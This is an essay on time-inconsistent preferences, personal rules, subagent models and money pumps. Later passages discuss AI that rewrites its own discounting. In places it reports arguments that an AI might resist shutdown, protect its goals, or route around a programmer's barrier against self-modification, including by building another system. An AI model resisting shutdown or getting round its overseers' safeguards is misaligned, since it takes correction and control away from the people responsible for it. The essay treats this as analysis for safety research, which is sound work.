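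In an open-ended series, both patience and impatience can sustain themselves, even with the same rewards and discounting. If she expects to keep waiting as long as she has never given in, but to give in every time after a single lapse, waiting is her best choice on each occasion. If she expects to give in later whatever she does now, she may as well take the 16. After a lapse, however, she could forgive herself and start again, which would suit all her remaining selves. If she foresees that, the lapse has no consequences and the rule has no force. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole avoid this problem in a 2004 model by assuming that people are unsure how much willpower they have and infer it from their past behavior. A lapse then lowers her confidence in herself, and she can't restore it just by deciding to.

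Ainslie and Monterosso's main argument that people treat choices as precedents is a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Turning down today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke after today, turning it down seems unnecessary. So abstaining today is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that today's cigarette has no physical effect on her later choices, so it must matter as a precedent. But it may well have such an effect. In Becker and Murphy's model, a cigarette today adds to the stock of past consumption, which makes tomorrow's cigarette more appealing. By fixing her future smoking, the angel removes both this effect and the precedent, so the thought experiment can't show which of them had been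 keeping her from smoking.

### Experiments on bundling

Kirby and Guastello offered college students the same choice between a smaller reward and a larger, later one for each of five successive weeks. Students who had to decide for all five weeks at the start chose the larger reward more often than those who decided week by week. In a third condition, students chose each week, but the experimenters suggested that their current choice might predict later ones. This suggestion had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when the rewards were money rather than food.

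In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested bundling on eight rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as a fixed amount delayed by three seconds. When each lever press determined the next three rewards instead of one, all eight rats were more willing to wait. This suggests that bundling doesn't depend on human culture. It isn't evidence of bargaining, though, because the apparatus bound the rats to their choice, so they didn't need to predict their later choices.

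People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and in most earlier experiments the bundles were larger in total than the single rewards. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this flaw by keeping the totals constant. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, with both sums paid in one, three or nine installments. People found the two options equally good when the $1,000 option's first payment was delayed by 266 days with single payments, 443 days with three installments and 715 days with nine. On average, this was close to what adding up hyperbolically discounted values predicts, but individuals varied a great deal.

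*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review from 2019, covers four bundling experiments, three of which found the effect. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that, among cigarette smokers, the effect was larger for delayed losses than for delayed gains. The arithmetic of bundling therefore has reasonable support, but there is weaker evidence that people bundle their own choices without an experimenter to link them.

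Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that thinking about future choices can make people less patient. When they offered students a free snack, either a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt, 47.5% took the cookie if they knew of no further choice, and 70% did if they expected the same choice a week later. In a similar experiment with magazines, 67% of participants predicted that they would pick a highbrow magazine the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group did so. When students chose between 100 rupees at once and 175 rupees two weeks later, 37% took the smaller sum, compared with 65% of those who knew they would have the same choice again in a month.

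These people seem to have adopted the plan worth 23.5 in the table, to indulge now and wait next time. To test what happens without the optimism behind that plan, Khan and Dhar told one group that their choice today was the best indicator of their choice next week. In this group 53% took the cookie, compared with 90% of those who expected a second choice but had not been told this. That fits Ainslie's claim that self-control depends on self-prediction. However, 47% took the cookie in that experiment when they had only one choice, so the warning seems to have removed an excuse to indulge without making people more patient than they would have been with a single choice.

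Khan and Dhar also tested a situation like the angel's visit. When they told students that next week's snack would be a yogurt whatever they chose now, 90% took the cookie now, as we would expect from the angel story. But when next week's snack was going to be a cookie, only 42.5% took one now, about the same as with a single choice. By Ainslie's reasoning, fixing next week's snack either way should have encouraged indulgence. This is a mild test, because a cookie next week is much less serious than a lifetime of smoking.

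Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann looked for self-prediction more directly. They had two hundred adults do long, boring tasks twice, a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much they intended to do, how much they expected to do, and how they would revise these figures after seeing their performance. The participants showed little awareness that one performance would predict the next. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. He accepts that the effects of bundling in the laboratory "have not been dramatic," and attributes this to short series and small rewards.

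### What a personal rule costs

Ainslie calls the terms of these bargains personal rules. A rule works best if it draws a line the person can't easily move, so "no cigarettes" is easier to defend than "few cigarettes." This also makes rules rigid. Suppose the hyperbolic agent has a rule of always waiting for the 30, and one week the earlier reward is 29 instead of 16. On Tuesday, the 29 is worth almost twice as much to the agent as 30 on Wednesday, and even on Monday it is ahead by 14.5 to 10. Both selves would prefer to take it, but the agent may refuse for fear that an exception will weaken the rule. Ainslie and Monterosso mention misers whose strict thrift makes them worse at business. They also think that rules favor things people can count, such as money, over goods like a night's sleep or the company of friends.

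When a rule allows exceptions, people are tempted to invent more. A smoker may permit herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and she can't move them, but she will be tempted to find other special days. She also has reasons not to notice her lapses, since the self that wants to smoke doesn't want to be stopped and the self that wants to quit doesn't want to lose confidence in the rule. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to a country that has threatened war under certain circumstances and, when they arise, looks for a way not to have seen them. This is how they explain why people who "eat like a bird" mysteriously gain weight.

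Noticing a lapse can be worse. Suppose the hyperbolic agent has kept its rule for months. It thinks it will have a 90% chance of waiting at each of the next four choices if it waits today, and a 50% chance if it gives in. The difference is worth 0.4 × 6.65, or 2.66, which justifies losing 1 today. After a lapse it might put these chances at 40% and 30%. The difference is now worth only 0.67, so it gives in again, which confirms its low opinion of itself. Clinicians call the fall in confidence after a lapse the abstinence violation effect, and have described it in smokers, dieters and alcoholics. In one experiment, alcoholics craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk it, whether or not they had, so the drug's chemistry alone probably doesn't turn a slip into a binge.

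After breaking a rule, a person may limit the damage by deciding that the rule never covered that situation. A student who loses her nerve when speaking in class may conclude that she can't talk in class. This protects her courage elsewhere, but she no longer has any reason to try in class. Ainslie and Monterosso think that some addictions persist in the same way, as areas where a person expects to fail and therefore does. They even suggest that a drinker whose rules make her sober life too narrow may be better off binging occasionally than obeying them perfectly. The occasional binges would then be a compromise that she had drifted into without any of her selves choosing it.

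### Whether the agent is the person

If selves only reach agreements, it is unclear who has the stable preferences that economists attribute to a person. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's website on the theory, describes the self as a population of learned processes with no government over them. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, goes further in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), arguing that an economic agent is anything whose behavior fits a consistent set of preferences, and that such an agent need not be a whole human being. An insect, with its few fixed aims, is closer to the textbook agent than a person is. Over a lifetime, a person is more like a country, whose policies may be consistent for a while and then change with the government.

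Ross thinks economics still applies to people, because they come to resemble economic agents as others need to predict them. Friends, employers and lenders reward those who keep to a recognizable character and penalize those who don't, so a person learns to tell a story about herself and live up to it. In a later book on gambling, Ross and three colleagues also adopted Ainslie's bargaining model. The agent is then a pattern sustained by private bargains and social pressure, and it may last for a career or only for an afternoon in a market.

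This reading explains why the same man can be a careful investor at work and a reckless gambler at night, without our having to decide which is the real one. It also fits how people use social pressure to stick to their plans, for instance by announcing a diet to their friends. But social pressure can't fully explain how people stick to their plans if they also keep rules that nobody else knows about.

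Some philosophers would reject Ross's starting point. Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are comparative judgments that help to cause choices, so a pattern in the choices is at most evidence of preferences. If an agent is nothing but the pattern, then saying that a woman keeps to her diet because she prefers to be healthy hardly explains why she keeps to it. Ross can reply that we can treat a pattern as an agent if it lets us predict new choices, such as how a group of buyers will respond to a higher price. He needs some such condition anyway, because without one agents would be too easy to find, just as Shah could find a utility function for any behavior.

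A further objection comes from Ainslie's own theory. Today's self resists temptation because it cares about rewards that will go to later selves and remembers what earlier ones did. The selves can bargain only because they share a memory and a body. They also share the consequences of their choices, as the selves of Laibson's trader share its wealth, so the careful investor will have to pay the gambler's debts. The whole person gains or loses from what these agents do, though Ross may be right that the consistent agent is often only part of the person.

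### A consistency that depends on expectations

A trader can exploit a naive discounter by selling it the 30 on Monday and the 16 again on Tuesday, charging a fee each time. An agent that keeps its rule can avoid this by accepting the first exchange and refusing the second, as an agent with a stable ranking would. Someone who saw only its choices could mistake it for an exponential discounter with a δ above 0.53. But on Tuesday it still values the 16 more than the 30, considered alone, and it refuses because accepting would change what it expects itself to do later.

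The trader could therefore try to persuade the agent that this Tuesday is an exception. If he succeeds, the agent can again take the 16 while expecting to wait next time, and it will pay him for the exchange. He needs a new plausible excuse each time, but he doesn't need to offer better terms. These excuses wouldn't work on an agent whose ranking really was the same every day.

This gives partial support to the premise that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. An agent that foresees its reversals can use that foresight to behave consistently without binding itself or changing how it discounts. But greater foresight doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that correctly predicts it will give in has no reason to hold out.

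The same steady behavior can have other causes. In his 2021 article, Ainslie distinguishes resolve, his name for treating a choice as a test case, from suppression, in which a person keeps a temptation out of mind or dampens its appeal. In two studies, researchers altered activity in a frontal brain region, which changed how often people waited for a larger reward but not how much they valued the rewards. Such control doesn't seem to depend on precedents, and a lapse of attention could end it even if the person still had confidence in herself.

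Ainslie also distinguishes both from routine. A person can take a different route to work several times and go back to the old one without trouble, but a few missed runs without a good excuse may end a habit of daily running. To predict whether an agent will remain consistent, it would help to see what it does after an exception, since even a long unbroken record doesn't show this.

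## Several drives in one agent: vetoes, votes and compromises

Ainslie's selves take turns, and whichever is present chooses. Drives can also act at the same time, as when someone is hungry, tired and behind with work. The agent's behavior then depends on how the drives combine. Each drive might be able to block a change, the majority might decide, or the agent might go by a weighted sum of the drives' utilities. Even if every drive is coherent, the agent as a whole may not be, though it doesn't always lose anything as a result.

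### Drives with a veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a pizza eater with two drives. One ranks pizza with pepperoni above pizza without it, and the other does the same for mushrooms. The agent accepts a swap only if the new pizza is no worse by either ranking. So it will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either or both toppings, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

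This agent has a preferential gap between the two pizzas, the kind of missing preference that completeness rules out. If it were indifferent, it would take the mushroom pizza as soon as someone added a slice to it, but it still refuses because it would lose its pepperoni. No utility function fits its choices if we treat a gap as a tie, because pepperoni would have to score the same as a mushroom pizza both with and without the extra slice, yet the agent prefers the larger mushroom pizza.

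Wentworth shows that drives with vetoes can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each drive scores every option, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when every drive scores B higher. Two drives are enough for the pizza eater, but more complicated preferences may need many. Because the construction works for all such preferences, finding gaps in an agent's preferences doesn't show that it really contains separate drives.

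A financial market behaves similarly. Each trader refuses deals that would leave them worse off, and the deals traders accept depend on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on earlier trades. Wentworth argues that a market therefore has no utility function in general, although markets are the standard example of something hard to exploit.

### A pump that forces nothing

A gap doesn't determine what an agent will choose. The pizza eater sticks with what it has, but another agent with the same gap might pick either option, and a dealer could exploit that. Suppose this second agent has a whole pepperoni pizza, A. It accepts the dealer's offer to swap A for a mushroom pizza, B, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It then accepts an offer to swap B for A−, a pepperoni pizza with a slice missing, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A, which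 both drives rank higher. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997.

Unlike the scholar with cyclic preferences, this agent could have refused either swap without acting against a preference. Thornley therefore proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule will refuse A− after trading A for B.

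Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can work out what it would choose later. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The rule could conflict with that preference only by excluding Y as worse than X. But Z is worse than Y, so both options would then be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down. If the agent didn't know what was coming, Thornley would attribute its loss to ignorance rather than to its preferences.

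Gustafsson nevertheless bases his case for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* on pumps like this one. An agent with gaps in its preferences may permissibly take each step, yet together the steps lead to a sure loss, and he takes this as a sign that the preferences are irrational. He also holds that rational choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On this view, a whole pepperoni pizza that is no longer available can't count against a smaller one that is, so Thornley's rule has no rational basis. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also depend on his case for completeness, because their pumps assume it.

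That principle may be right about rationality, but it is less useful for predicting how machines will behave. An engineer can build an agent that avoids the loss by remembering what it has turned down, whether or not its reasons count as rational. If capable agents avoid dominated strategies, then they have a reason to adopt some rule of this kind, but not necessarily to fill the gaps in their preferences.

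*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends Thornley's idea to choices that involve chance. Its agent considers whole plans, and when several are acceptable, it avoids any that was worse than another at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule and reasons backward from its later choices never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have followed. If the agent instead chooses a new favorite plan at every step, the result requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.

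Such a rule might gradually fill the gaps. Suppose the agent trades pepperoni for mushroom, expecting no further offers, but the dealer then offers it the smaller pepperoni pizza. It now has to keep the mushroom, even though it has no preference between the mushroom and the smaller pepperoni. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. If its preferences are also transitive and chance plays no part, its choice among the best options of the different groups stays open, however many surprises it meets.

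In the comments, Wentworth objects that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. We can tell where the mule is going once it starts walking, but it could have gone either way. This doesn't reassure Wentworth, because Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. A system that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the off button might then act to keep anyone from pressing it. Petersen replies that we can learn where the agent lacks a preference from what was permissible at the start, and that this lack is what matters for shutdown. Wentworth's point seems stronger if we want to predict what the agent will do once it has started a plan.

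### A deal between John and David

Vetoes can protect an agent from losses but also block changes that all its drives would prefer. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the earlier claim that there is nothing wrong with gaps in preferences. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

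They can do better with a contract. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on ten of thirty evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other twenty they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
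| John gives up his, and a coin toss decides whether David does | 0 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 50 |

The last row gives averages over the coin toss. If both give up their vetoes for certain, only John benefits. With the coin toss, they have on average the same number of anchovy pizzas as before and ten pepperoni pizzas in place of ten mushroom ones, so both gain. Once they have signed the contract and tossed the coin, they rank all three toppings or treat some as tied, and their preferences fit a utility function.

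Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever there are two options, one better than the other, and a third that the agent can't compare with either. They conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them. They also list problems with the argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider each swap, which makes more sense if a designer or an evolutionary process sets their preferences in advance. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely to come up, and their bargaining must not break down.

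Petersen's agent could get the same gain without filling its gaps first. It compares whole plans, and both drives rank the coin toss above keeping the vetoes, so its rule excludes keeping them. But the result looks much like what Wentworth and Lorell predict. If an agent can randomize, any plan that can't be improved for one drive without making it worse for another maximizes some weighted sum of the drives' utilities. An observer could then describe the agent as having picked weights at the start and stuck to them.

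Gaps also cause trouble when the agent doesn't know what it is choosing. Suppose a coin toss has put a pepperoni pizza in one closed box and a mushroom pizza in the other, and someone adds an extra slice to whatever is in the left box. However the coin fell, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left box anyway, because it offers the same chances of slightly better pizzas. The agent can do so and still have a gap between pepperoni and mushroom.

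### Two against one

Majority choice removes the gaps but can produce cycles. The table's numbers fit an example from Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011). Three drives rank streams of payments over three days. One counts only the first day, one halves the value of a payment for each day of delay, and one counts every day equally.

| Stream | Only day 1 counts | Each day of delay halves value | All days count equally |
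|---|---|---|---|
| X: (10, 10, 10) | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Y: (11, 4, 16) | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Z: (12, 4, 13) | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The least and most patient drives rank Y above X, the least patient and middle drives rank Z above Y, and the middle and most patient drives rank X above Z. An agent that goes by the majority therefore prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, although none of its drives has cyclic preferences.

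A dealer can charge this agent 0.1 from the first day's payment for each swap. The agent swaps X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, with a two-to-one majority each time, and ends up with (9.7, 10, 10), which every drive ranks below the original stream. Foresight doesn't protect the agent, because the dean's repaired scheme works here too. The dealer first offers X less 0.1, then Z, and finally a choice between X and Y, and accepting any offer is final. The majority would choose Y over X at the end, so it would accept Z at the second step. The first choice is therefore between Z and X less 0.1. The majority prefers X less 0.1, so the agent pays 0.1 for X, which it could have kept for free.

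The drives with the highest and lowest discount factors outvote the middle one on the choice between X and Y, because Y moves payments from the middle day to both ends. The middle drive therefore doesn't decide every vote, unlike the median voter in many models of elections. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule produces a cycle among some streams if there are at least three voters who differ only in their discount factors, and no majority shares the same discount factor. The proof needs a wide choice of streams, so an agent that faces only a few options may never run into a cycle. A dealer also has to know which options to offer and in what order.

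### The average of two consistent drives

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its drives' utilities can satisfy all four axioms at every moment, because any such sum is itself a utility function. But like the hyperbolic discounter, it can still reverse its plans. One example is an agent that gives equal weight to two exponential discounters, one with a discount factor of 0.9 per period and the other with 0.5.

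| Delay in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient drive | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Impatient drive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The average weight the two drives give a payment falls by 30% over the first period, 24% over the second and 19% over the third. The impatient drive soon gives later payments almost no weight, so the patient drive largely determines how the agent compares them. The agent takes 10 now over 14 next period because the 14 is worth only 14 × 0.70 = 9.8. If both payments are a period further away, it prefers the 14, which is then worth 7.4, to the 10, which is worth 7. It therefore plans to wait for the 14 but takes the 10 when the time comes, even though the patient drive always favors waiting and the impatient drive always favors the 10.

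Some familiar agents are averages of this kind. Jackson and Yariv show that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a payment t periods away is 1/(1+t), the formula for hyperbolic discounting. Laibson's trader, who counts today in full and every later day at half, behaves like the average of a drive that cares only about today and a drive that counts all days equally. The monopolist who pumps the trader could therefore also pump an agent that averages these two drives, provided the agent doesn't foresee its own reversals.

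The problem isn't specific to averages. In the version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* that appeared in 2015, Jackson and Yariv prove that no reasonable compromise is time-consistent if the members of a group discount at different rates. The group chooses a single stream for everyone, and each member values it by exponential discounting. The theorem concerns a collective utility function for the group that meets these conditions:

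- Unanimity: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later with the same payment put in front of them, and periods in which the streams are identical make no difference.
- Smoothness: small changes in the stream lead to small, regular changes in the group's utility.

Under these conditions, the group has to discount at the rate of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group adopts that member's preferences and ignores everyone else's.

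The streams X and Y show how an intermediate discount rate can fail. The drive that counts only the first day and the drive that counts all days equally both prefer Y, but an agent that compromised on a discount factor of 1/2 would choose X. An intermediate rate can avoid this conflict when there are only two periods or when each stream contains a single payment. Drives with the same discount factor can also compromise consistently, however much they differ in other respects.

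Jackson and Yariv also asked people to choose streams for others. They simulated discounting with tokens of three colors, which each recipient could exchange for cash at different rates. About three quarters of the choosers showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. This suggests that people who try to be fair to others with different discount rates tend to make time-inconsistent choices. It doesn't show that a smoker or a procrastinator has several drives with different discount rates, although the theorem makes that a possible explanation.

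### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that "time-consistent" in Jackson and Yariv's theorem also assumes that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without this assumption, a group that compromises can stick to its plans by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period.

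For the drives with factors 0.9 and 0.5, the weights start out equal and become 0.64 and 0.36 after one period. The agent then values 14 next period at 10.6, which is more than 10 now, so it waits, as it had planned. After eight periods, the impatient drive has less than 1% of the weight. The agent never goes back on a plan, but its behavior depends on how long ago it started. Offered 10 now or 14 next period, it takes the 10 in the first period and waits in every later one.

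In *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, Milgrom (2024) finds a related conflict for a group whose actions affect the situation it will face next. An efficient policy maximizes a sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights, but efficiency also requires decisions in the distant future to favor the more patient members. A policy can meet both conditions only if one member has all the weight.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a similar theorem for reinforcement learning, where agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier events. Pitis assumes that each objective and the combined agent satisfy the four axioms, that their plans stay consistent, and that the combined agent is indifferent whenever all the objectives are.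 By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the agent's value for any plan must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. If the weights are the same in every situation, consistency requires the agent to have the same discount factor as every objective with nonzero weight, which is impossible when those objectives discount differently.

In Pitis's example, an agent can work or play in each period. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

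| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up always playing, which has the lowest value of the four. It loses 2.2 without trading with anyone. Foresight alone doesn't prevent this. If the agent expects to play from tomorrow on whatever it does today, working today is worth 0.8 in total and playing is worth 1, so it plays. A personal rule of the kind Ainslie describes could help. If the agent expects a single lapse to lead to playing forever, working is worth 3 and playing is worth 1, so it works.

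Pitis's own solution is for the agent to track one extra number per objective, which adjusts the weights as Millner and Heal's formula does. After playing once, the agent gives play a lower weight and then works. But this binds it permanently to its original weights. Pitis doubts that this is fair if the agent's values change later, and suggests letting the influence of the original weights fade. If the agent in the example gradually comes to value an occasional break, under one setting it plays once, works for 14 periods and then plays every tenth period. By its original standards, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for the best plan.

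### Which combinations can be exploited

Of these agents, only the one that decides by majority vote has a ranking that a dealer can money-pump even if the agent foresees every offer. An agent with vetoes has no single utility function, but it can avoid a sure loss by remembering what it has turned down. However, it may miss gains that all its drives would favor. An agent that averages its drives with fixed weights has a utility function at each moment, but no single one covers its choices at different dates. It is open to the same losses as any other present-biased agent, including losses from its own procrastination. If its weights instead change by Millner and Heal's formula, it has one fixed ranking of dated payments and nobody can money-pump it, although it appears increasingly patient as it ages.

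Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests that a capable agent would replace its vetoes with a deal between its drives. If the drives discount differently, the agent's consistency over time depends on whether it can hold them to that deal. If the deal is permanent, the patient drive ends up with nearly all the influence in later periods. The impatient drive has little reason to object when it agrees to this, since it hardly values those periods. If the drives can renegotiate on equal terms in every period, the agent again acts on a fixed average of the two, and its plans reverse.

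## An AI that can rewrite its own time preferences

If an agent's drives can renegotiate in every period, no deal between them lasts. A machine with access to its own code might fix this by changing its preferences once, so that its later selves want to keep the deal. The coherence argument relies on something like this self-modification, because it assumes that capable agents get rid of whatever leads them into dominated strategies.

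### Why a system might repair itself

The argument for self-repair goes back to Omohundro, who also devised the example of the circular taxi rides. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources without any benefit by the system's own standards. Evolution removes a vulnerability only if the situations that expose it arise. Omohundro described a male bird that took its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring. A self-improving system can look ahead, so it has a reason to remove vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet.

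Omohundro (2009) added in *AGI-08 Talk* that the system will do this provided it doesn't take too many resources. He also remarked that a system is often irrational as a whole because its parts conflict, even though each part is rational, as with the drives that vote or average.

In the same talk he argued that such systems will protect their utility functions, since a system with different goals would stop pursuing its present ones. It isn't obvious what this means for a hyperbolic discounter. If the agent keeps the discount formula 1/(1+t), it will overturn Monday's ranking on Tuesday. It has to change the formula to protect what it wants on Monday.

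Yudkowsky's version has a stronger condition. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, optimization that is strong and general enough will remove any behavior that is worse than an alternative the agent could find with little computation. Even "an incoherent collection of shifting drives and desires" may notice that it has wasted $150 on taxis and modify itself. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so the conclusion is only that people won't be able to predict any large, specific incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent, because the agent can foresee and remove whatever they can foresee with little computation.

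The entry also lists ways the argument could fail. The process that produces the agent might leave in some kind of incoherence that the agent also tolerates. An incoherence might do no damage, and so not be worth any computation to remove. Or someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and then prevent it from modifying itself. Laibson's trader in a competitive market is close to the case where incoherence does no damage. Its preference reversal is easy to predict, but two swaps at market prices return it to where it started.

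Grace makes a weaker claim, that incoherence creates a pressure toward coherence. The pressure can act on the agent, on whoever designs or selects it, or through competition with more coherent agents. Grace's example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function must fit these purchases, by Shah's argument. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting the owner's money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

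This reply to Shah depends on agents having preferences apart from their behavior. In the comments on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would be little help in designing an artificial liver. He thinks nobody yet knows what it would mean for a real agent to maximize expected utility in this internal sense. Shah accepts that coherence arguments can move an agent from having goals weakly to having them strongly, though neither he nor Grace knows how large the effect is.

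In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists the conditions for pressure toward coherence to change an agent from within. The agent must detect its incoherence, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, respond to the possible loss by wanting to be coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. Grace adds that, for all anyone knows, the pressure is so weak that it often makes no difference. A naive discounter fails the first condition because it expects its later selves to agree with it.

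### Freezing Monday's plan

Miller and Yampolskiy describe what a sophisticated discounter with access to its own code could do. It could replace the weight 1/(1+t) with

1/(1+t+m)

where m is the number of days since the change. On the day of the change m is zero, so nothing is different yet. The table shows what happens to the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday if the agent makes the change on Monday.

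| Day of judgment | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday, old formula | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Tuesday, new formula | 8 | 10 | 30 |

On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent weights the 16 by 1/2 and the 30 by 1/3, as it did on Monday. It now prefers the 30, so it waits without having to resist anything.

Every later self uses the weights that Monday's self gave to each date, because t + m is the number of days from the change to the reward. The agent still isn't an exponential discounter, and Monday's self wouldn't want it to become one. On Monday, the agent prefers 20 in eleven days, which it values at 1.67, to 16 in ten days, which it values at 1.45. If it switched to exponential discounting with a δ of 0.6, it would take the 16 on the tenth day, because the 20 would then be worth only 12.

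Oddly, the agent becomes more patient as it ages. On the day of the change, it halves the value of a reward for one day's delay, but nine days later it takes off only an eleventh. Offered 16 at once or 17 the next day, it takes the 16 for the first two weeks and always waits from the sixteenth day on. It still indulges on Monday, though. Offered 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday, it takes the 16, because Monday's self prefers that. The rewritten agent thus carries out the plan to indulge today and be patient from tomorrow, which Khan and Dhar's students seemed to make and which dieters fail to follow.

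Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent sticks to its plans in all environments if and only if, at each later time, the weights it gives future rewards are its original weights all multiplied by the same number. Exponential discounting meets this condition because each passing day multiplies every remaining weight by 1/δ. It is the only formula that does so while measuring delays from the current day. Any other consistent agent has to keep track of a fixed starting date, as Miller and Yampolskiy's does.

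### Reasons to leave the formula alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented it from altering its utility function, perhaps to preserve a function they thought was safe. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold. He says that if programmers gave a system a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build another system to run the modified computation. But getting around a barrier takes effort, and the agent in the example gains only 2 from the change. A safeguard might therefore be enough to protect an inefficient discount formula, even if the system would break that safeguard to avoid being switched off.

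The agent might also dislike changing itself, or have conflicting values. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who wants above all to marry a very charitable person, but who dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. This person could remove the dislike, but would then become someone who doesn't mind such neglect. The example gives a good reason to live with a conflict between values held at the same time. It gives a weaker reason to leave a preference reversal in place, because Monday's self gives up nothing it wants when it fixes Tuesday's weights. An agent that valued its later selves' freedom to decide would be an exception, since tying them to Monday's ranking would take away some of that freedom.

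Third, the agent may have an easier way to control its later selves. If the payments on Tuesday and Wednesday are the only ones coming, a binding order for the 30 is worth as much to it as rewriting its preferences. If the payments are in money, it may not even need to bind itself. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. Even at 10% interest a day, the agent could borrow 27 on Tuesday against the 30 due on Wednesday, which beats taking the 16. Its plans for spending the money might still reverse, as those of Laibson's trader do, so the loan solves only part of the problem.

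They also suggest a stranger method, in which the agent reduces its future self's intelligence or corrupts its information. The later self would know that its past self was the better judge, and might follow the old instructions for fear of making a bad mistake. This works only if the earlier self can say in advance what to do in most situations. The agent here becomes more consistent by making itself less capable, contrary to the usual expectation that removing inconsistency makes an agent more capable.

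Finally, the change may take time that the agent needs for something else. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of self-improvements. Because the universe is expanding, each nanosecond of delay puts some resources permanently out of the AI's reach, so the AI may put off the change. This alone would explain only a postponement, but an agent that puts too much weight on the present is prone to keep postponing.

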